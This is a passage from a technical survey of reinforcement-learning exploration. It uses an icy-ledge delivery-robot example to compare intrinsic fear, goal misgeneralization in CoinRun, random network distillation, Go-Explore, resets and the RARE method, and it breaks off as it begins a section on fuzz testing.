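An agent can also forget what it has learned. Suppose the robot has fallen, and the stand-in network's estimate for braking on the ledge is −5. The robot then coasts there or stays away, so it collects no new data on braking there. But each time it brakes correctly on dry ground and does better than the network predicted, the shared parameter for braking rises, which also raises the estimate for the ledge. In a table, the estimate would stay at −5 because updates for dry ground wouldn't affect it.

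*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) found that deep Q-networks forget disasters they have learned to avoid. As a policy gets better at avoiding a disaster, the disaster makes up a shrinking share of the training data, even if the learner samples from everything it has experienced. A larger penalty does not solve the problem, because it has no further effect once the steps that contain it have dropped out of the replay buffer.

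The simplest test was a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each action moves it left or right by about 0.01, with some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but the player falls off if it goes past 1. The solution is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The network soon learned a good policy, but with further training it began always moving right, and the player fell again. In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, the network settled into a constant rate of failures.

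Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts whether a disaster is near. The learner keeps one store of states that came shortly before a disaster and another of states that were well clear of one. The second network trains on equal numbers from each store, however rare disasters have become. Its prediction F, a probability, then lowers the Q-learning target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′),

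where λ sets the size of the penalty. With this addition, the player in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. The warning has to come early enough. In Adventure Seeker, the researchers counted the last five states before a fall as dangerous, but in Cart-Pole five steps was too late to save the pole, so they used 20. Intrinsic fear also raised the score in three Atari games, although in one of them, Seaquest, the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues also tried simply showing the original network more of the disasters, and found no improvement.

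They prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε. This works well for states that a good agent has no reason to enter, but the delivery robot needs to cross the ledge. Suppose the store of dangerous states contains only the ledge, and the store of safe states comes from successful crossings, so that one in eleven safe entries is the ledge. The second network would then estimate the probability of danger there as 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/11), or about 0.92, however many times the robot had crossed safely. With λ = 10, the penalty for reaching the ledge would be about nine points, while the tenth choice and the crossing together earn two, so the robot would learn to stay off the ledge.

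### States in which two explanations agree

An agent can visit a state in every episode and still learn the wrong rule for it. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by getting past obstacles to a coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned exactly the same reward, and the agent had learned to go to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. They distinguish it from cases like Amidar,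 where the agent stops doing anything sensible, whereas the CoinRun agent still dodged obstacles competently. They argue that goal misgeneralization can be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach very bad states.

Further tests helped show what the agent had learned. Its value network gave high estimates at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

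When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Even this small change helped because an agent that ran to the end of those levels could miss the reward.

An agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident, so the success rate alone would have hidden the problem. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could reflect better dodging.

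The delivery robot could make the same mistake. If every training route has its ice at the eleventh point, "coast on ice" and "coast at the eleventh point" work equally well, and even a million visits to the ledge would not distinguish them. Coverage measured by visits on this route would still be excellent. A few routes with ice at the fourth point would be more useful than all the extra visits, because a robot following the wrong rule would fall there.

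### Wider exploration and unseen situations

If narrow experience causes these failures, broader experience should reduce them. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) first tested this on a 5 × 5 grid, with an agent that stored what it learned in a table instead of a neural network. In training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach an adjacent corner. It earned 2 points for reaching that corner and lost 0.04 points for each step that did not reach it. In the test, the agent started from a third corner.

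The experiment compared two exploration strategies. One took the action that looked best, except for an occasional random action. The other added a bonus for actions the agent had seldom tried in its current state. Over 1,000 episodes, both agents learned the best route from the training corner. In 100 repetitions, only the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the new corner. Since a table cannot generalise, the difference must come from which squares and actions each agent had tried. The extra visits did not improve the training score, so a designer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to add the bonus.

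For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues trained several value predictors and steered the agent towards actions for which their predictions differed. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, the median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of a comparable method without this exploration. On Crafter, a survival game, changing only the exploration method raised the score from 4.3% to 11.7%. Crafter has no separate set of test levels, so the gain may come from faster learning.

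The type of exploration mattered too. Two methods that sought out all uncertainty, including randomness that more data can't remove, did worse on Procgen than a plain deep Q-network.

These results are average scores, which can be good even if the robot always brakes on the ledge, so they are only indirect evidence that exploration prevents rare disasters.

### Extra states as data augmentation

The grid experiment is easy to explain, because the test began in a square that the agent could have visited in training. It is harder to explain why exploration should help in states that no policy could have reached during training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of training examples, such as a photograph in different colours, so that a network learns to ignore the alteration.

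In one example, an agent must reach the centre of a small cross-shaped world. Each of four training tasks starts the agent on a different arm, against a different background colour. An agent that always takes the best route sees each arm with only one colour, so it can choose the right direction from the colour alone. If the agent first wanders between the arms, it sees all sixteen combinations of arm and colour, and colour no longer predicts the right direction. It still never sees a fifth colour in training, because nothing it does can change the colour.

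Their method, also called Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps that ignore the reward. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ended up, and trains only on this second part. In the cross-shaped world, an ordinary agent learned the four training tasks but did not consistently solve tasks with a new background. The Explore-Go agent did significantly better on the new-background tasks across 100 repetitions.

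Explore-Go seemed to improve results in 3 of the 16 Procgen games and slightly worsen them in 2, with no clear difference in the other 11. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploratory phase failed to reach interesting new states. That phase also used up steps that the ordinary agent could train on.

A network may not need all these visits to generalise. The best evidence again comes from CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a follow-up by a different group, placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, although it had seen them only in that 20% during training. So it needed only enough variation in the coin's position to make the right rule more successful than the wrong one.

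The amount of variation needed depends on the environment. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region in one corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent continued to rely on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large. Jiang and colleagues suggest combining exploration with other methods to improve generalisation.

### When extra states make the estimates worse

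Extra states can also do harm, because Q-learning calculates each target from another estimate. Suppose an exploring robot makes the right tenth choice but has never tried either action on the ledge. Its target for that choice is 1 plus an estimate of the ledge's value, and if the estimate is 5 points too high, so is the target. Exploration takes agents to many states where the network has little data on the actions its own policy would take next.

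Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, measured this in Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms in which the agent has to find a goal. They trained on 200 layouts and tested on 200 others that the agent could not have reached in training. Adding some random steps to the replay buffer of a deep Q-network slightly improved its test performance but increased the average error in its value estimates over all states of the training layouts.

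Explore-Go avoids much of this error because the agent follows its own policy after the exploratory phase and observes the results. In Four Rooms, one component of Jiang and colleagues' method, which runs several copies of the agent with different amounts of exploration throughout training, covered a larger share of the state-action pairs than Explore-Go. But its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on the new layouts, so ranking the two methods by coverage alone would have put them in the wrong order.

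Explore-Go also improved test performance in a first-person 3D maze, where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accurate values, and that most of their tasks consist of reaching a particular place.

A dangerous environment adds another difficulty because exploration can end the episode. Suppose the delivery robot began each episode with between zero and ten random choices. A wrong choice would end about 82% of episodes before the random phase was over, and those episodes would provide no training data. The robot would reach the ledge during the random phase in only about one episode in 11,000.

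## How exploration strategies distribute visits

The delivery robot may reach the icy ledge in every training episode or in one out of ten trillion, depending on its exploration strategy. The simplest strategies only add randomness to the robot's choices. Others keep track of what the robot has seen and direct it towards what it hasn't. This works very well for 22 state-action pairs, but less reliably when the states are camera images.

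### Random action noise

*Epsilon-greedy* exploration has one setting, ε, which is the probability that the agent takes a random action at each step. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, half of the random picks also select the highest-valued action, so the agent takes that action 95% of the time.

A robot whose ten preferred choices all lead toward the ledge therefore reaches it with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Each preference that leads elsewhere replaces a factor of 0.95 with 0.05, which makes a visit 19 times less likely.

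| Preferred choices that are wrong | Episodes that reach the ledge |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One | 1 in 32 |
| Five | 1 in 4.1 million |
| All ten | 1 in 10 trillion |

With three or more wrong preferences, the robot gets there less often than it would by choosing at random throughout.

The preferences an agent learns depend on the reward. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) illustrates this with three grid worlds that share the same layout and best policy. In one, only the goal earns a reward. The other two add small rewards along the way, which make the goal easier to find in one case and harder in the other. Giving the delivery robot one point for each right choice would make its goal easier to find, while a small reward for stopping early would teach it the wrong preferences.

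*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) compared epsilon-greedy with a directed method, EMU-Q, on a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. As the chain got longer, the steps needed to find the reward grew exponentially for epsilon-greedy and linearly for EMU-Q. But when the agent lost a point in every state before the goal, the two did about equally well. The penalties probably helped because they made familiar actions look worse than untried ones.

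Exploration noise keeps causing accidents after the robot has learned the route. A robot that has learned to coast on the ledge still brakes there 5% of the time, so it falls in about 3% of its training episodes. Those falls are harmful on real ice, but they also keep giving the network data on what braking does, which it might otherwise forget.

### Bonuses for rarely visited states

An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the reward that the agent trains on as

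r = e + i,

where e comes from the environment and i is the bonus. If n(s) is the number of visits to a state so far, two common choices are i = 1/n(s) and i = 1/√n(s). After 1,000 random episodes that include one visit to the ledge, the second formula gives a bonus of 1 there and about 0.03 at the first choice.

The bonus helps only if the agent takes it into account many steps in advance. If the robot just picks whichever action it has tried less often at its current point, it alternates between right and wrong at every choice. Half its episodes then get past the first choice, a quarter get past the second, and exactly one in 1,024 reaches the ledge, the same rate as random choice.

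A robot that heads for the least-tried pair anywhere on the route does far better. It repeats the right choices it already knows until it reaches a point with an untried action, then takes that action. An episode can end in twelve ways, counting each wrong choice, the fall and the crossing. The robot never repeats an ending while another is untried, so it has tried all 22 pairs after 12 episodes. Random choice needs 3,072 episodes on average just to try both ledge actions. It takes 1,024 to reach the ledge for the first time and another 2,048 to return and take the other action.

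The agent can do this planning through its value estimates. Once the ledge has a high bonus, Q-learning passes that bonus back to the tenth choice, then to the ninth, and so on. *Optimism* has a similar effect without a separate bonus. The agent assumes that each state-action pair is as good as the data still allow, so pairs with little data look attractive until it has tried them.

### Exploration as the only task

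Reward-free exploration, in which the agent only collects data, can guarantee visits in proportion to reachability. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents an algorithm that explores this way. It is for games in which two players act at the same time, but a single learner controls both during exploration, so the method is easy to apply to one robot.

The learner counts its visits to each state-action pair and keeps the set of transition probabilities consistent with its data. It then constructs an artificial problem of reaching a pair with too few visits. It finds the policy that does this best under the least favourable probabilities in the set, runs that policy for a batch of episodes, updates the counts and repeats.

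The size of the batch is

N = ln(1/δ) / p, rounded up,

where p is the smallest reachability of any relevant pair and δ is an acceptable probability of failure. The reason is that if each episode succeeds with probability at least p, all N miss with probability at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−pN) = δ. With δ = 0.01, a pair that the agent can reach every time needs a batch of five episodes. A gust of wind that occurs once in a million episodes needs about 4.6 million.

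In He and Parker's setup, the learner knows in advance which states exist, which actions are available and which transitions are possible, and has to discover only the transition probabilities. For a robot in an unfamiliar city, a designer would have to know about a ledge before including it in the list of states.

### Prediction error as a substitute for counts

Counting visits fails when nearly every camera image is new, because nearly every state then has the same exploration bonus. One remedy is a *pseudo-count*. A model estimates how common each image is, and the change in its estimate after a visit is used to calculate a substitute for the count. Visits to similar images therefore also raise an image's pseudo-count.

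Burda and colleagues use prediction error instead. In *random network distillation* (RND), a target network with random, fixed parameters turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target's output has no meaning in itself, but how well the predictor matches it can indicate familiarity, because the predictor tends to be accurate on images similar to those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

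"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" then tests RND on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly obstacles and rewards that can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent acting at random takes, on average, several hundred thousand steps to pick up the first key and several million to leave the first room. With RND, the average score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without an exploration bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But in another game, Pitfall!, the algorithm found no positive reward with or without RND.

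RND can also make an agent visit dangerous states more often. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and moving in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

The treatment of death may also contribute. In the main experiments, the bonuses that the agent expects to collect continue after a game ends, so an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to get back. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms this way than when death ended the bonuses. A delivery robot with the same bonus might visit the ledge far more often than its deliveries require. The extra visits are useful in a simulator, but on a real street they risk expensive damage.

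### Noise, fading bonuses and what counts as new

An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation can collect the bonus forever by watching a television that shows random static, because the static never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge. Their game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so it was impossible to predict whether a step near a doorway would take the agent into the next room. An agent with this type of bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400. RND avoids the problem because its target is a fixed function of the current image.

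Useful bonuses, by contrast, fade as the predictor learns what a room looks like, so the agent has to use the room to reach the next one before the bonus disappears. Burda and colleagues found that RND handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that require many coordinated steps. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, which means leaving easier doors shut and giving up immediate rewards. The bonus was too small to make up for those lost rewards, and the agent saved the keys only rarely, by accident. Once the bonus at the ledge has faded, only the task reward and any remaining noise bring the delivery robot back there.

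A bonus can also fade in a state the agent has never visited. The predictor is a neural network, so training on many dry paths may reduce its error on an icy ledge that looks similar. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, to make bonuses more consistent. Its analysis treats the distributions for different states as independent, but the paper acknowledges that similar states may have similar distributions in practice.

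All of this depends on which differences between states the robot's designers choose to count. If they group states by street, the ledge is no longer new once the robot has walked along the dry part of the street. If they count every change in the light as a new state, the robot can keep finding new states while standing still. The right grouping for safety would separate ice from dry ground and ignore the light, but the designers need some idea of what is dangerous to choose it.

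### Maximising the entropy of visits

An agent can also aim directly for a high-entropy visit distribution. For the robot's 22 pairs, the best policy achieves 3.94 bits out of a theoretical maximum of 4.46 and reaches the ledge in about 18% of episodes, about 180 times as often as random choice. It makes the wrong first choice 31% of the time because it has to cover the early wrong choices too.

However, a policy loses little under this objective by never visiting the ledge. The best policy that avoids it achieves about 3.80 bits, 4% below the maximum. A learning algorithm could therefore get within a few per cent of the maximum, which would usually count as a success, and still miss the only dangerous place on the route.

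Designers commonly measure entropy over states instead of state-action pairs, which changes the result completely. A robot that never tries a wrong choice still spreads its visits perfectly evenly, because it visits each of its eleven states once per episode. It reaches the ledge every time, but its entropy is the same whether it always brakes there, always coasts or does some of each.

| Exploration strategy | Training episodes that reach the ledge | Training episodes that end in a fall |
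|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Least-tried action at the current point | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Epsilon-greedy, all preferences right, ε = 0.1 | 60% | 3% |
| Least-tried pair anywhere, first 12 episodes | 17% | 8% |
| Maximum entropy over pairs | 18% | 9% |
| Maximum entropy over states | 100% | anything from 0% to 100% |

### Coverage that the final policy keeps

An agent's policies over the course of training can together cover a space that none of them covers alone. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues looked for this effect in a grid world where narrow corridors connect a central room to several others (*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, 2026). They sampled 50 episodes from snapshots of policies trained with RND, several entropy-based methods and a method that learns a collection of distinct skills. Several of these methods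 discovered many regions during training, but their policies often concentrated on one region at a time.

Pratticò and colleagues attribute this to exploration targets that change during training. Under RND, a new room is rewarding until the predictor has learned it, and then the agent goes elsewhere. The predictor may later forget the room, which makes it rewarding again. Entropy-based methods send the agent to under-represented states, but the set of under-represented states changes as data accumulate.

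Their own method, ROVER, trains one policy whose visits are spread out. When the states can be listed, it minimises

J = Σ d(s)², summed over all states s,

where d(s) is the share of the policy's visits that go to s, with later steps counting for less. The sum is smallest when all shares are equal, and 1/J can be read as an effective number of states. Without the discount for later steps, it is about 3 for the random delivery robot and 11 for one that always chooses correctly. For images, ROVER learns a representation and spreads visits over that, so its idea of even coverage depends on which images the representation treats as similar.

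ROVER estimates J from a learned model of the environment. Where the model has no data, it predicts roughly zero visits to any state, and since J is a sum of squares, going there appears to carry no penalty. ROVER therefore adds an imaginary *sink state* and assigns all unexplained visits to it. The designers set the penalty for visiting the sink. A low penalty encourages the policy to explore, and a high one keeps it near familiar states. In a deliberately harsh test, in which the model trained only on the latest batch of data, the policy without a sink kept losing and rediscovering the first few rooms. With the sink, it expanded into new rooms and continued to visit the old ones.

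In a maze and a row of five rooms, each with just over 100 states, ROVER visited every state in substantially fewer steps than competing methods. Rerunning the trained policy covered the space with about a tenth as many samples as the original exploration. Training took about 70 steps per state, rising from 2,800 steps for 43 states to 10,800 for 153. Pratticò and colleagues designed the grids to expose the problem that ROVER addresses, and they describe the experiments as a diagnostic, not a test of the method at scale.

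One of their additional experiments shows that spreading visits more evenly does not always produce better training data. They trained offline learners on the data each method had collected. Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), the skill-based method, had spread its visits more evenly than ROVER, whose data were denser near the start and along the corridors. With conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions with little data, the learner reached the farthest room only when trained on ROVER's data, taking 26 steps. With the data from every other method, it ran out of time at 300 steps.

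A second offline algorithm, without this caution, did better on distant goals with CIC's data, averaging 143 steps compared with 222 with ROVER's. That difference is uncertain because the results varied greatly between the seven runs. The result for the cautious learner is clearer, and it is to be expected because a pessimistic learner needs good data on only one complete route.

### Wide coverage and high reward

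*Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) measured both coverage and reward in simulated physical tasks. It divided a few physical quantities into a grid and counted how many cells each agent entered during training. The agents had no access to this grid. In the first task, the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright, and the cells combine the cart's position with the pole's angle. In the second, the agent catches a ball in a cup, and in the third, it spins an object with a finger.

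The study compared its method, HTC², with three others, each added to the same learning algorithm. HTC² rewards futures, up to 16 steps ahead, that the agent's learned representation does not yet capture well. ICM rewards errors in predicting what happens next, RIDE rewards actions that change the learned representation of the state, and E3B rewards novelty within an episode.

| Method | Swing up a pole: cells, reward | Ball in a cup: cells, reward | Spin an object: cells, reward |
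|---|---|---|---|
| HTC² | 4,320, 580 | 2,655, 959 | 5,542, 965 |
| ICM | 3,862, 127 | 2,681, 940 | 5,429, 958 |
| RIDE | 3,760, 0 | 2,732, 964 | 5,412, 956 |
| E3B | 3,385, 0 | 2,665, 946 | 5,514, 928 |

By the end of training, the method with the widest coverage also had the highest reward in every task. Among the other methods, coverage and reward matched much less closely. HTC² covered the fewest cells in the ball task but had the second-highest reward, and E3B had the second-widest coverage in the spinning task but the lowest reward. In the spinning task's averages over all of training, E3B narrowly had the widest coverage but still the lowest reward, while RIDE had the narrowest coverage and the highest reward.

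These differences are mostly small, and there is little evidence for them. The study reports four runs per method, but the spreads it gives for cell counts in the ball and spinning tasks exactly match what two runs would produce.

The gap between coverage and reward is largest in the pole task, where RIDE entered 87% of the 4,320 cells and earned no reward. The cells don't record speed, so a pole that swings quickly through the upright position falls in the same cell as one that balances there. An agent can visit almost the whole grid without reaching the state that earns the reward. Similarly, a grid that recorded the delivery robot's position but not its speed could hide a dangerous situation, because arriving on the ledge slowly and arriving fast would fall in the same cell.

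### Exploring only useful behaviour

Much of a large state space is not worth visiting. *Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot asked for a cup when several are on the table. The robot should try one cup after another rather than wave its arm at random, pick up a plate or keep lifting the same cup. An agent that tried every possible arm movement would take far too long to find the right cup.

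Their proposal is to explore only among the things that human or scripted demonstrators do. For a list of states, they define uniform coverage as

cov = 1 / Σ 1/(N(s) + λ), summed over all states s,

where N(s) is the number of visits and λ is a small positive number. A state with few visits adds a large term to the sum, so it lowers the score a great deal. Focused coverage uses the same formula but includes only states that the demonstrators visit with at least some minimum probability.

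Such an agent uses a network that learns to predict a demonstrator's action at a given moment in a demonstration. Its inputs are the current state, a set of states from other demonstrations that serves as its history, and a number measuring how well the history and the rest of that demonstration together cover the space. In use, the history consists of the robot's own earlier attempts, and the designers set the coverage number high. Without further training, the network then favours actions that led demonstrators somewhere the robot has not yet been.

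Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on Libero, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. When they did not tell the robot which task to do, it found and completed the right one in a third to half as many attempts as a robot that only imitated the demonstrators. Adding random noise to the imitator's actions helped somewhat when it wasn't told its task, but made it considerably worse when it was. When a real robot arm had to touch each of two objects within five attempts, the method succeeded roughly 40% more often than plain imitation. In a simulated kitchen, it did about as well as the best methods that continue to learn by reinforcement.

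These are good results if the goal is to complete a task in few attempts, and a robot that stays close to demonstrated behaviour should also break fewer things. The method does this by leaving out whatever the demonstrators avoided. Suppose they guided the delivery robot across the ledge 1,000 times without an error. Applying the formula to pairs instead of states, with λ = 1, gives those records a score of 91 for focused coverage and 0.09 for uniform coverage. The focused score does not count the ten wrong choices or braking on the ledge.

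More exploration would not fill the gap, because the network only changes how often it chooses each action that the demonstrators took. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may require exploration beyond the demonstrations, but leave open how to do it. Skilled demonstrators also rarely get into trouble, such as a skid, so the robot would have little chance to practise recovering.

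## Returning to rare and dangerous states

A robot can reach an icy ledge once and learn almost nothing about it. To learn how to act there, it has to return many times, and researchers have found several ways to arrange this. Many of these methods deliberately put the agent in danger, which conflicts with the aim of keeping it safe while it learns.

### Why one visit is not enough

One reason to return to a dangerous state is that the outcome of a single visit depends partly on chance. Suppose braking on a ledge causes a robot to fall one time in ten. A robot that brakes there once will probably get across, and its only record of braking there will be a success. Even after 100 tries, its estimate of the risk could easily be 5% or 15%.

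The other reason is that networks learn in small steps. Suppose braking on the ledge always causes a fall, but successes on dry ground have raised the network's estimate for braking there to 1, while its estimate for coasting there is 0. The target after a fall is −10. If each update moves the estimate 1% of the way to the target, the first fall lowers it from 1 to 0.89, and braking still has the higher estimate. It takes ten falls to bring the estimate below 0. A robot that chooses at random needs about 20,000 episodes to fall ten times, and in the meantime further successes on dry ground push the estimate back up.

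### Replaying stored steps

A replay buffer stores past steps, so the learner can train on the same fall repeatedly without the robot having to fall again. An ordinary buffer picks stored steps at random, so it rarely picks a single fall among a million steps. *Prioritised replay* favours the steps that the network predicts worst. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it as a baseline, in which the probability of drawing a step is proportional to the network's loss on it, a measure of how far the estimate is from the target. The learner therefore trains on an unexpected fall far more often than on a routine choice on dry ground.

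However, the fall still happened only once. If the robot braked on the ledge and happened not to fall, the learner can train on that success a thousand times without learning that one such attempt in ten ends in a fall.

The buffer also contains no data beyond the states that earlier policies reached. Suppose crossing the ledge takes two decisions, and every stored episode ends in a fall at the first. A policy that has learned to coast at the first decision will reach the second, where the buffer has no data. Only a new visit can show what the current policy does there and what happens as a result.

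### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, suggested two reasons why agents that follow exploration bonuses often fail to get back to promising places. One is *detachment*, in which an agent leaves a place before it has finished exploring there and then has no incentive to return. They imagine an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then happens to enter the eastern one and explores all of it. By then it has used up the bonuses on the way to the unexplored half of the western maze, and its network may have forgotten the route. A replay buffer could prevent this in theory, but it would have to be very large, and large buffers can make training unstable.

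*Derailment* happens when exploratory actions take the agent off the route to its target. With ε = 0.1, a delivery robot that knows the whole route reaches the ledge in only 60% of episodes. If the route had 100 choices, the robot would reach the ledge in 0.6% of episodes.

The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of places the agent has been, with similar states grouped into cells. For each cell, it stores the best known sequence of actions that leads there. It then repeats four steps:

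1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those with few visits.
2. Return to that cell without any exploratory actions.
3. Explore from there, for example by acting at random.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and update a cell's record if the agent has found a better way to reach it.

A simulator can return to an earlier state instantly by saving its complete internal state and reloading it. Suppose the delivery robot always resumes from the furthest point it has reached and then chooses at random. On average, it makes ten wrong choices before its tenth right one, so it reaches the ledge in about 11 episodes instead of 1,024.

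A stored sequence of actions may work only if everything happens exactly as before. A further phase therefore uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a policy network that can cope with random variation.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reported an average score of 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On Pitfall!, where no earlier algorithm had scored any points under the same test conditions, the average was 6,954, slightly above the human average. When the researchers defined cells by features such as the room, the player's position and the keys, the average on Montezuma's Revenge rose to over 1.7 million, exceeding the human record.

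"First return, then explore" also tests Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that must put an object on a chosen shelf and is rewarded only for success. PPO, a standard algorithm, never earned a reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. The best evidence that returning matters comes from a third agent, which earned bonuses for rarely visited cells. It used the same cells as Go-Explore but discovered only a fraction of them, even with 50 times as many frames.

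Go-Explore searches for new places and high scores without specifically checking whether the agent is safe there. Its success also depends on how states are grouped into cells. If the ledge shares a cell with the dry path before it, the archive keeps only one of the two, and the robot may never restart on ice.

### Starting episodes on the ledge

A *reset* starts an episode in a chosen state instead of the usual one. If the delivery robot starts on the ledge, it can try both actions in two episodes, braking in one and coasting in the other. Choosing actions at random from the beginning of the route took 3,072 episodes on average. Resets also reduce the number of episodes needed to produce ten falls from 20,000 to ten.

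Designers who know about the ledge can put the robot there directly. If they don't, the robot has to find the ledge once by itself, and after that they can return it there as often as they like. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi et al., 2024) studies this more limited ability to reset only to states the agent has already observed. It proves that such resets let an agent learn efficiently in any environment with low coverability, provided that its candidate value functions include the correct one for the best policy. The GOLF algorithm, which learns without resets, needs Bellman completeness, a much stronger condition. Resets help partly because the learner can take the same action many times from a restored state and average the results, so it depends less on other estimates that may be wrong.

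### Restarting where the agent performs badly

An agent with an archive of thousands of states still has to choose which one to restart from. Gros and colleagues propose RARE, a method that periodically tests the agent and restarts it where it seems to have the most room for improvement.

While the agent learns, RARE archives states where the network's value estimate changes unexpectedly from one step to the next, or where random network distillation indicates that the state is unfamiliar. It then reduces the archive to a small, varied selection. On one racing map with roughly 155,000 possible states, the selection contained 151 states.

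Next, RARE runs the current policy many times from each selected state and each ordinary starting state. In the experiments on reaching a goal, each estimate of the success probability had to be within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives about 740 runs per state for this precision. At that rate, evaluating 151 states once would take over 110,000 runs, compared with 10,000 training episodes between evaluations. RARE can use a great deal of simulation even when it saves training episodes.

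The method then estimates the *regret* at each state, which is how much better the agent could do there:

R(s) = E_best(s) − E_π(s),

where E_π(s) is the current policy's result and E_best(s) is the best result from any earlier evaluation of similar states. If there is no earlier evaluation, E_best is set to 1. One variant starts more episodes from states with high regret, and the other replays more of the episodes that began there. Both also keep some weight on the ordinary starting states so that the agent does not forget its original task. As the agent gets better at that task, the weight shifts towards the archive.

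Using regret instead of the failure rate avoids wasting effort on states where the agent can't prevent failure. In one test, the map had a narrow alley where random control failures made many crashes unavoidable. A version of RARE without the regret estimate kept returning to the alley after the agent had little left to gain there. The full method spent less time there and performed better.

But the regret estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the delivery robot brakes on the ledge at both the first and second evaluations. Its success rate is 0 both times, so the best earlier result is 0 and the estimated regret is 0, even though the robot could cross safely by coasting. RARE gives every state a minimum priority, so training can still return to the ledge, but it no longer treats the ledge as urgent.

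Gros and colleagues tested RARE on Racetrack, in which an agent steers a car to a finish line without hitting a wall. On one map, a deep Q-network reached the goal with probability 0.5, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. On the simplest of the three main maps, RARE did about as well as the alternatives. In a grid world with a door and moving obstacles, the deep Q-network never found the goal, with or without prioritised replay, while RARE did better than Go-Explore. All these averages leave out training runs in which the agent never reached the goal, so they don't show how reliably each method trains a usable agent.

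The benefit may not carry over to every kind of task. Scherer's bachelor's thesis, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025), applied RARE to simulated robots with continuous controls. RARE often improved the probability of surviving an episode, but the size of the gain depended on the robot, the task and the reward.

### Training on the failures that testers find

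Testers can also supply the restart states. *Fuzz testing* generates many unusual inputs in search of ones that make a program fail. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025), Eniser, Lin and colleagues fed the states found this way back into training.

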